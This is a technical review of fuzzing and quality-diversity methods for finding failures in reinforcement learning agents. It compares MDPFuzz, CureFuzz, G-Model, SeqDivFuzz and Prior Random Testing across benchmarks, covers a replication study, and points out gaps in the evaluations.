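Quality-diversity search gives every kind of behaviour an equal place, however rare it is. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to trained agents. They described each episode by two features of the agent's behaviour and divided the possible values into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, called a behaviour map. Their main algorithm, MAP-Elites, repeats four steps:

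1. Pick a starting condition from the map and change it slightly.
2. Run the agent from the new start.
3. Find the cell that matches the agent's behaviour.
4. Keep the new start if the cell is empty or if the agent earned less reward than in the episode already there.

The search can therefore keep a mild failure in one cell even if it has found much worse ones in other cells. A second algorithm, Novelty Search, does not use the reward and searches only for unfamiliar behaviour.

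The researchers tested MAP-Elites and Novelty Search on three standard problems. In Lunar Lander the agent lands a spacecraft, in Bipedal Walker it walks a two-legged robot over obstacles, and in Taxi it collects and drops off a passenger on a grid. Each method ran 5,000 tests, repeated with 10 random seeds. The table shows the change relative to random testing, with the MAP-Elites result first.

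| Problem | Features chosen by hand | Failures found | Cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | Up to +206%, +152% | +189%, +138% |
| Bipedal Walker | Average distance to the goal and average body angle | +30%, +56% | No significant change |
| Taxi | Number of actions to pick up and to drop off the passenger | +12%, −23% | No significant change |

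MAP-Elites found more failures on all three problems, but a wider range of failures only on Lunar Lander. There, the number of cells containing a failure grew slightly less than the number of failures. This is still a good result, because later failures often land in cells that already contain one. In Bipedal Walker, MAP-Elites found 30% more failures but no clear increase in variety.

Mazouni and colleagues also measured how far apart the final states of the failures were, and for Lunar Lander this measure gave the opposite result. The final states were up to 30% less spread out than with random testing. The researchers suggest that the spacecraft first touched the ground in many different places but then crashed against the same edge of the terrain. If so, an engineer who wants to fix the first landing would see many different failures, but they might all count as one for an engineer who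 wants to fix the final crash.

### Trading likely failures for different ones

*The Pursuit of Diversity*, by Antony Bartlett, Cynthia Liem and Annibale Panichella, measures differences between starting conditions rather than between behaviours. It extends Indago, which uses a failure predictor to search for dangerous starting conditions. The new version, Indago-Nexus, searches for starting conditions that have a high predicted risk and differ from those it has already selected.

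Risk and difference often conflict, so the search keeps every start that no other start beats on both. It then picks either the riskiest of these or the best compromise between the two goals. It runs the agent only after choosing its tests.

Bartlett and colleagues compared it with the original Indago on the same parking, humanoid and driving agents. They counted each cluster of trajectories as one distinct failure. The table gives medians over 50 runs.

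| Agent | Indago-Nexus: distinct failures | Indago: distinct failures |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 7 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 |
| Driving | 5.5 | 3 |

In parking, Indago-Nexus found more kinds of failure than Indago but fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5). This is better evidence of a real gain in variety than the Lunar Lander result, where the number of failures also rose.

In the driving experiments, how varied the failures looked depended on whether inputs or trajectories were compared. Bartlett and colleagues also measured how evenly the failures were spread across clusters, using an entropy score. The score rose from 34 to 72 for trajectories but fell from 62 to 57 for starting conditions, even though the search was designed to make starting conditions differ more. A tester therefore can't assume that varied starting conditions and varied crashes go together.

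The number of kinds of failure found also depends on what the tester records. Bartlett and colleagues tracked position over time for the parking and driving agents, but only vertical movement for the humanoid. Falling forwards and falling sideways can involve similar vertical movement, which may partly explain why they found only one kind of humanoid failure.

No single configuration was best for every agent. In parking, choosing the riskiest start instead of the best compromise reduced the number of distinct failures found from 7 to 3 or 4, fewer than the original Indago found. In driving, the same choice with one distance measure raised the number from 5.5 to 6, but the first failure took more than twice as long to find.

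### When the map or the measure changes

The new methods thus still require scenario-specific design. The tester must supply a rule for measuring how different two episodes are, in place of a hint about how close an episode is to a crash.

Mazouni and colleagues examined how much this rule matters by testing the walker with four behaviour maps. Depending on the map, MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing, while Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20% fewer to 90% more. Neither algorithm filled significantly more cells with failures than random testing did on any map. MAP-Elites's more consistent results make it the safer choice for a tester who doesn't know which features matter, but all four maps used features that earlier researchers had designed specifically for this walker.

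An independent test was less favourable. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the 2024 quality-diversity method to four agents that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests. In Mountain Car, the method needed an average of 656 tests to find a first failure, compared with 2,177 for random testing. But in Cart-Pole it needed 1,617, compared with 492 for random testing, and it had no advantage with the other two agents. Every successful episode in Cart-Pole earns the same reward, so the reward couldn't guide the search towards failure.

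Lin and colleagues also measured how widely each method spread its 10,000 starting conditions. The quality-diversity method found many failures, but its spread was far below that of random testing on all four agents. They explain that after finding a failure, the method concentrates on small changes to that starting condition. In the Cart-Pole run they plotted, it missed a whole group of failures in which the cart started near the left edge, almost still. They report that running more tests would hardly help.

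This contradicts the earlier findings less than it seems to. Lin and colleagues measured the spread of all starting conditions, including those that led to success, while Mazouni and colleagues measured the variety of behaviour. Starts that are close together can still lead to varied behaviour. But the missed group of failures is a weakness under either measure. Poor settings may partly explain it, since Lin and colleagues had published settings only for Lunar Lander and adapted those for Taxi to the other three problems.

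In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a 2026 journal article, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues try to remove the need for a hand-made map. They allow for randomness in each episode, which the 2024 experiments had switched off, and use it to define a general behaviour map that requires no knowledge of the task. They report that the search can adapt to this map, and that quality-diversity search increases variety without significantly reducing the number of failures found. This is the most direct attempt so far to make such a search independent of the scenario, but they tested it on only three environments.

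Even a general map would contain tests specific to one agent. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) point out that most methods produce tests tailored to the agent under test. A behaviour map places each start in a cell according to what one agent did from there. Retraining may change what the agent does from that start, so the tester has to rerun the saved tests to find out which cells they now fill.

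## Comparisons and replications of general-purpose fuzzers

Pang and colleagues proposed MDPFuzz as a single framework for testing any agent, to replace methods that each suit one scenario and find one crash path. Other general-purpose fuzzers have followed. If these fuzzers solve the problems of the earlier methods, they should work on new tasks with little redesign and find more kinds of crash. Several teams have compared the fuzzers with each other and with random testing, and one team has repeated the original MDPFuzz experiments.

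### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

MDPFuzz first runs the agent from random starting states for two hours, then spends 12 hours mutating the promising ones:

1. For each stored start, make a small random change and run the agent again. Divide the change in total reward by the size of the change to the start. The result is the start's sensitivity.
2. Pick a stored start with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
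3. Mutate it at random, within limits that keep it realistic, and run the agent.
4. If the agent crashes, record the new start. Otherwise, store it for further mutation if it earned less reward than its parent or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states.

To judge whether a sequence is unfamiliar, a fuzzer could compare it with every earlier one, but this took 157 seconds per test with 3,000 stored sequences. MDPFuzz instead estimates how densely earlier sequences fill the region around the new one. By the Markov property, the density of a whole sequence is

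p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

This requires only two models, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states, each a mixture of 10 bell-shaped distributions. The calculation took 0.25 seconds regardless of how many sequences came before.

MDPFuzz counts a sequence as new if its density is below 0.01. In one example, a sequence has a density of 0.008, so MDPFuzz stores its initial state and updates the models. Similar sequences then have a density of about 0.048 and no longer count as new.

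Pang and colleagues found 598 crashes across five agents in four environments. The environments included the driving simulator CARLA, the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, and Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding.

| Agent | Tests in 12 hours | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,587 | 164 | 4.6% |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 3,160 | 89 | 2.8% |
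| Bipedal Walker | 6,695 | 129 | 1.9% |
| ACAS Xu, neural-network version | 161,628 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Coop Navi | 530,805 | 80 | 0.015% |

The density settings were the same for all five agents, which is some evidence that the method is general. But without random testing for comparison, the counts don't show how much the search helped.

### Repeating the experiments

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, presented in September 2024, Mazouni and three co-authors first tried to reproduce MDPFuzz's results with the original code and found several bugs. In Coop Navi, the program stored references to starting states instead of copies. The stored states changed as each episode ran, so the fuzzer mutated final states, including crashes. In Bipedal Walker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. Each environment also had its own fuzzer built in, which made the code hard to apply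 to a new task.

Mazouni and co-authors fixed the bugs in MDPFuzz and compared it with a version that had no density model. The simpler version found more crashes in three of the four environments, the opposite of what Pang and colleagues had reported. It was also much faster. Outside CARLA, it ran as many tests in less than six hours as MDPFuzz ran in 12. Mazouni and co-authors suspect that the version without density guidance in the original comparison still calculated the densities but ignored them, which would have hidden its speed advantage.

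They then reimplemented both versions from the published description and added Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, for seven problems in all. Each method had 5,000 tests per problem, so speed no longer mattered. The version without the density model still found at least as many crashes on every problem, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA.

Mazouni and co-authors tried 20 combinations of two of the density model's settings, and none made the model worthwhile. The threshold of 0.01 also hardly mattered, because most densities were either close to zero or extremely large, as one would expect from multiplying a hundred or more ratios.

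The evidence on CARLA is less clear. The density model helped there with the original code, but that code differs from the published formula in two ways, and each CARLA result comes from only three runs.

The density model also scales badly. When Lin and colleagues applied it to a simulated humanoid, analysing one test took about 553 seconds. Preparing 2,000 starts would have taken over 12 days, so they switched the model off.

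Both versions of the fuzzer beat random testing on six of the seven problems. On the seventh, Lunar Lander, all three methods did about equally well. This was also the hardest problem, with an agent that failed from only about 0.5% of starts. A scan of 4 million starts showed that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, but the fuzzers did not exploit this. The tie is worrying because testers need the most help when failures are rare.

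The replication's evidence on the variety of crashes is weak. In two-dimensional plots for CARLA and Coop Navi, the crashes from random testing were widely spread, while those from the fuzzers formed clusters. But the CARLA plot compresses 406 dimensions into two, so it may be misleading.

### Other ways to look for novelty

Later methods replaced the density model with other measures of novelty. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies*, use a diffusion model to generate starting states and favour those that lead to unfamiliar final states. They say their generator adapts easily to different search spaces. Other researchers call the method G-Model. SeqDivFuzz (2023) uses a neural network to compare a running episode with earlier ones, and stops it early if it looks like a repeat.

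CureFuzz measures the novelty of an episode with a curiosity score. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) compute this score from two neural networks with the same structure. T has fixed random weights, and P is trained to reproduce T's outputs on the states that the fuzzer has seen. The score is the average of ‖T(s) − P(s)‖² over the states in the episode. P has had little training on unfamiliar states, so its errors there are larger and the score is higher.

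CureFuzz then chooses starts in proportion to

E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd,

where r is the total reward, i is the curiosity score and d is how far the final state moves after a small change to the start. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each part. CureFuzz therefore favours starts where the agent does badly, the episode is unfamiliar or a small change has a large effect.

He and colleagues tested the same five agents as Pang and colleagues, for 12 hours each. The table gives average crashes over five runs.

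| Agent | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| Bipedal Walker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |

CureFuzz beat MDPFuzz on every agent, and its use of curiosity helped. G-Model did best on Coop Navi, but most of its crashes there came from agents that started near the edge of the allowed area.

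CureFuzz's advantage over MDPFuzz in the variety of crashes it finds depends on how finely the grid for counting different crashes is divided. For the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning, CureFuzz's crashes filled 10 cells and MDPFuzz's filled 9 when He and colleagues split each dimension into 5 parts. With 100 parts, the counts were 89 and 30. The study left out random testing, and it used Pang and colleagues' released code for MDPFuzz, which probably contained the bugs that the replication found.

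### Six methods under the same conditions

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (July 2026), Kang, You and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing. One was the quality-diversity search of Mazouni and colleagues, which looks for failures across a grid of behaviours. Each method ran five times on three agents, for 12 hours per run. A crash counted only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded from the same start, which shows that the crash was avoidable.

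The table gives the average number of crashes, with the share of tests that crashed in brackets.

| Method | Mountain Car | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
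| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three agents, but its lead over random testing was only 2% on Mountain Car, and its results on CARLA varied a lot (standard deviation of about 160 crashes). Random testing came second on Mountain Car and Bipedal Walker because it ran so many tests. If each test took a long time to run, the crash rate would matter more, and quality-diversity search would be the best choice for Bipedal Walker.

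Kang and colleagues also counted clusters of similar starts and clusters of similar trajectories. In the table, the first number is for starts and the second for trajectories.

| Method | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
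| CureFuzz | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |

On Mountain Car, every method scored 2.0 for trajectories, which is probably the minimum because the clustering method needs at least two clusters to compare.

Kang and colleagues' data doesn't support their conclusion that SeqDivFuzz is especially good at finding diverse crash behaviour. SeqDivFuzz does well on the variety of starting points, but its crashes on Bipedal Walker have the minimum score for trajectory variety. In the paper's significance tests on trajectories, random testing, G-Model and quality-diversity search share the top group, above the other three methods. By this measure, none of the fuzzers reliably finds more kinds of crash than random testing.

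They also report that different methods almost never found crashes from the same starting states, and infer that each method explores a different region. This inference is weak if they compared exact starting states, because even two runs of random testing would rarely pick exactly the same 15 numbers for Bipedal Walker. Comparing repeated runs of one method would show how much overlap to expect by chance, but they don't report such a comparison.

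### Opposite results on Bipedal Walker

In 12 hours of testing on Bipedal Walker, He et al. found 658 crashes with CureFuzz and 126 with MDPFuzz. Kang et al. also tested for 12 hours and found 1,000 with CureFuzz and 11,945 with MDPFuzz. The CureFuzz counts are fairly similar, so the main puzzle is why Kang et al.'s MDPFuzz count is 95 times as high as He et al.'s.

Most of the increase in crashes comes from running more tests. He and colleagues don't say how many tests they ran, but the original experiment by Pang and colleagues found almost the same number of crashes (129) in 6,695 tests. Kang and colleagues ran 359,301 tests, 54 times as many, but their crash rate was only 1.7 times as high.

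Part of the extra speed comes from the change of version. He and colleagues measured almost a second of analysis per test for the original MDPFuzz, compared with about a hundredth of a second for CureFuzz. Kang and colleagues chose an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication. It took 0.12 seconds per test in total, so it almost certainly had no density model. But the original experiment took about 6.5 seconds per test, so saving one second explains only a small part of the difference. The rest presumably comes from faster simulation or some other change in the set-up.

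CureFuzz could not benefit from the extra speed in the same way. Kang and colleagues say it discards so many stored starts that it ran out within eight hours. In each of its five runs, it began with 1,000 starts and found exactly 1,000 crashes. Most likely, CureFuzz drops a start once it has led to a crash, which would limit it to one crash per start. MDPFuzz keeps adding starts and has no such limit.

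The definition of a unique crash probably matters least, because neither study removes near-copies on Bipedal Walker. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the start or the trajectory differs, so near-copies count separately. Every Bipedal Walker crash fell in its own cell of the grid that He and colleagues use, so their count of distinct crashes equals the total.

The clash is therefore better evidence about speed and the handling of stored starts than about whether curiosity is a better guide than sensitivity. The 2026 benchmark also casts doubt on the original MDPFuzz result. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, MDPFuzz had a crash rate of 1.9% on Bipedal Walker, while random testing in the benchmark reached 1.8% on what appears to be the same publicly available agent. If it is the same agent, the original search was hardly better per test than choosing starts at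 random.

### Do one method's crashes help against another's?

Kang and colleagues also used each method's crashes to retrain the Bipedal Walker agent, then tested the new agent with all six methods. The table shows how the number of crashes changed.

| Crashes used for retraining | Found by the same method | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | −24% |
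| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | −20% |
| Quality-diversity search | −42% | +15% | +31% |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | +15% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | +26% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | −7% |

A developer who retrained the agent on crashes found by quality-diversity search would measure a 42% improvement by testing with the same method, but would find that the agent had become worse by testing with either random testing or MDPFuzz.

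SeqDivFuzz found by far the fewest crashes, but it was the only method whose crashes, when used for retraining, made the agent safer against all six methods. The number of crashes a fuzzer finds is therefore a poor guide to how useful they are, at least on this one agent. Every method's crash count before retraining is also lower in this comparison than in the main results (2,418 instead of 7,330 for quality-diversity search), and the difference is unexplained.

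After the agent was retrained on the crashes MDPFuzz found, its failure rate over 1,000 random starts fell from 1.6% to 1.3%. But retraining also created new failures, which made up about two thirds of the failures after retraining, so a developer would need to search again after each repair.

Kang and colleagues also trained a monitor to recognize an approaching crash from 25 steps of an episode. When trained on one method's crashes and tested on another's, it was always at least 93% accurate. They conclude that crashes found by different methods share common patterns. But the task was fairly easy. The crash examples were the last 25 steps before the robot fell, and falls may look alike by then even if they have different causes. A monitor that never predicted a crash would also score about 70%, because only 30% of the examples were crashes.

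The monitors' errors are better evidence than the lack of shared starts that the methods find different crashes. Assuming the same 30% share in the test data, monitors trained on crashes from random testing, MDPFuzz or quality-diversity search missed about a fifth of CureFuzz's crashes. A monitor trained on CureFuzz's crashes caught nearly all of those from random testing and MDPFuzz. CureFuzz therefore seems to find some kinds of crash that these methods miss, even though its trajectories formed only two clusters.

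### Knowing which tasks are hard

Kang and colleagues say much the same about the generality of fuzzers as Pang and colleagues said about crash-path search. They describe many fuzzers, including MDPFuzz, as "tightly coupled to specific environments, handcrafted features, or task-dependent assumptions". They say that moving to a new task often requires substantial redesign, retraining or manual tuning, though they don't measure how much. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) had also said that the field still lacked a universal and efficient testing framework.

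Lin and colleagues, by contrast, ask the tester for some knowledge of the task. Their method, Prior Random Testing, spreads tests evenly but begins where the task looks hardest. Suppose a quantity ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes at or near 1, which is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier test, and the one after that goes near 0.5. When a starting state has several quantities, the method sets them one at a time, each time considering only earlier tests that are close on the quantities it has already set.

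This rule puts extreme values first, which suits Cart-Pole because a cart that starts far from the centre is harder to control. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is at the bottom of the valley with no speed, so Lin and colleagues moved the early tests to the middle of each range.

They tried it on the same four rarely failing agents that were used to test quality-diversity search. The table gives the number of tests needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 runs.

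| Method | Cart-Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | Over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed the fewest tests on three of the four problems, although its lead over CureFuzz on the humanoid was not statistically significant. MDPFuzz needed the fewest on Mountain Car, where low rewards surround the failures and guide the search towards them. The guess about the hardest start was also slightly off there, because the failures were to one side of the middle. Prior Random Testing ran fastest on all four problems, taking 2.2 seconds on Mountain Car compared with 4.7 for MDPFuzz.

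The test counts also overstate MDPFuzz's lead, because they exclude the 2,000 safe episodes that Lin and colleagues first gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz to learn from. With these included, MDPFuzz used about 2,096 episodes on Mountain Car, close to the 2,177 that random testing needed. G-Model found a failure on the same task in only one of its 20 runs, despite its promised ease of adaptation.

The results suggest that a rough idea of what makes a task difficult can be more useful than a sophisticated measure of novelty. Lin and colleagues also trained three agents with different algorithms for each of three tasks. The main groups of failures were generally where they had predicted, so the same guess can work for several agents on one task. A new task needs a new guess, but guessing is less work than building a disturbance model. They did not test a driving scenario with dozens of interacting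 vehicles, where guessing well would be harder. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* proposes using a large language model's common-sense knowledge to identify what makes each environment challenging, which might reduce the work further.

### The missing comparison with crash-path search

The replication compares two versions of MDPFuzz with random testing, and the other three studies compare fuzzers and related generators of starting states. None of these studies compares fuzzers with AST or falsification. Biagiola and Tonella tested the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, but not against a fuzzer.

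A fair comparison with AST would be difficult because AST can change what happens throughout an episode, while these fuzzers choose only how it starts. Testers could let a fuzzer mutate whole sequences of disturbances and give AST the same disturbances to choose from. They could then replay each crash with a more reliable agent, as Kang and colleagues do, and count only the avoidable ones. They would also need to give both methods the same number of simulator steps, count kinds of crash as well as the total, and record each method's setup time. None of the studies covered here makes such a comparison, so there is no direct evidence on whether fuzzers find more crashes, or more kinds of crash, than AST or falsification.
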